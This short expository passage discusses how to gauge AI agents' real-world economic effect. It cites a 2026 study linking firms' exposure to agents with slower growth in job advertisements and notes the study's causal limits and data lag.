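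Paid work is the best guide for anyone who doubts that benchmarks measure the right skills. The RLI is the closest test to paid work, but it is expensive because people must grade every project, and it omits work with clients. Hiring data cover the whole economy. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) combined 34.8 million job advertisements by American public companies with records of AI agent use. Tsyvinski estimated each company's exposure to agents by measuring how closely its share price moved with total agent use.

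Companies whose exposure to AI agents was one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine. The difference was mostly in non-senior jobs. Exposure to AI use in general had no significant effect once Tsyvinski accounted for exposure to agents, which fits the idea that completing whole pieces of work matters more than answering questions.

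These figures can't show that agents were doing the missing jobs. Companies whose share prices move with agent use may have been hiring less for other reasons, or because they expected automation that hadn't happened yet. Hiring data also lag behind what agents can do. Agents may have been able to do much of a bookkeeper's work for months before advertisements for bookkeepers fall, so a forecaster who wants early warning still needs benchmarks.
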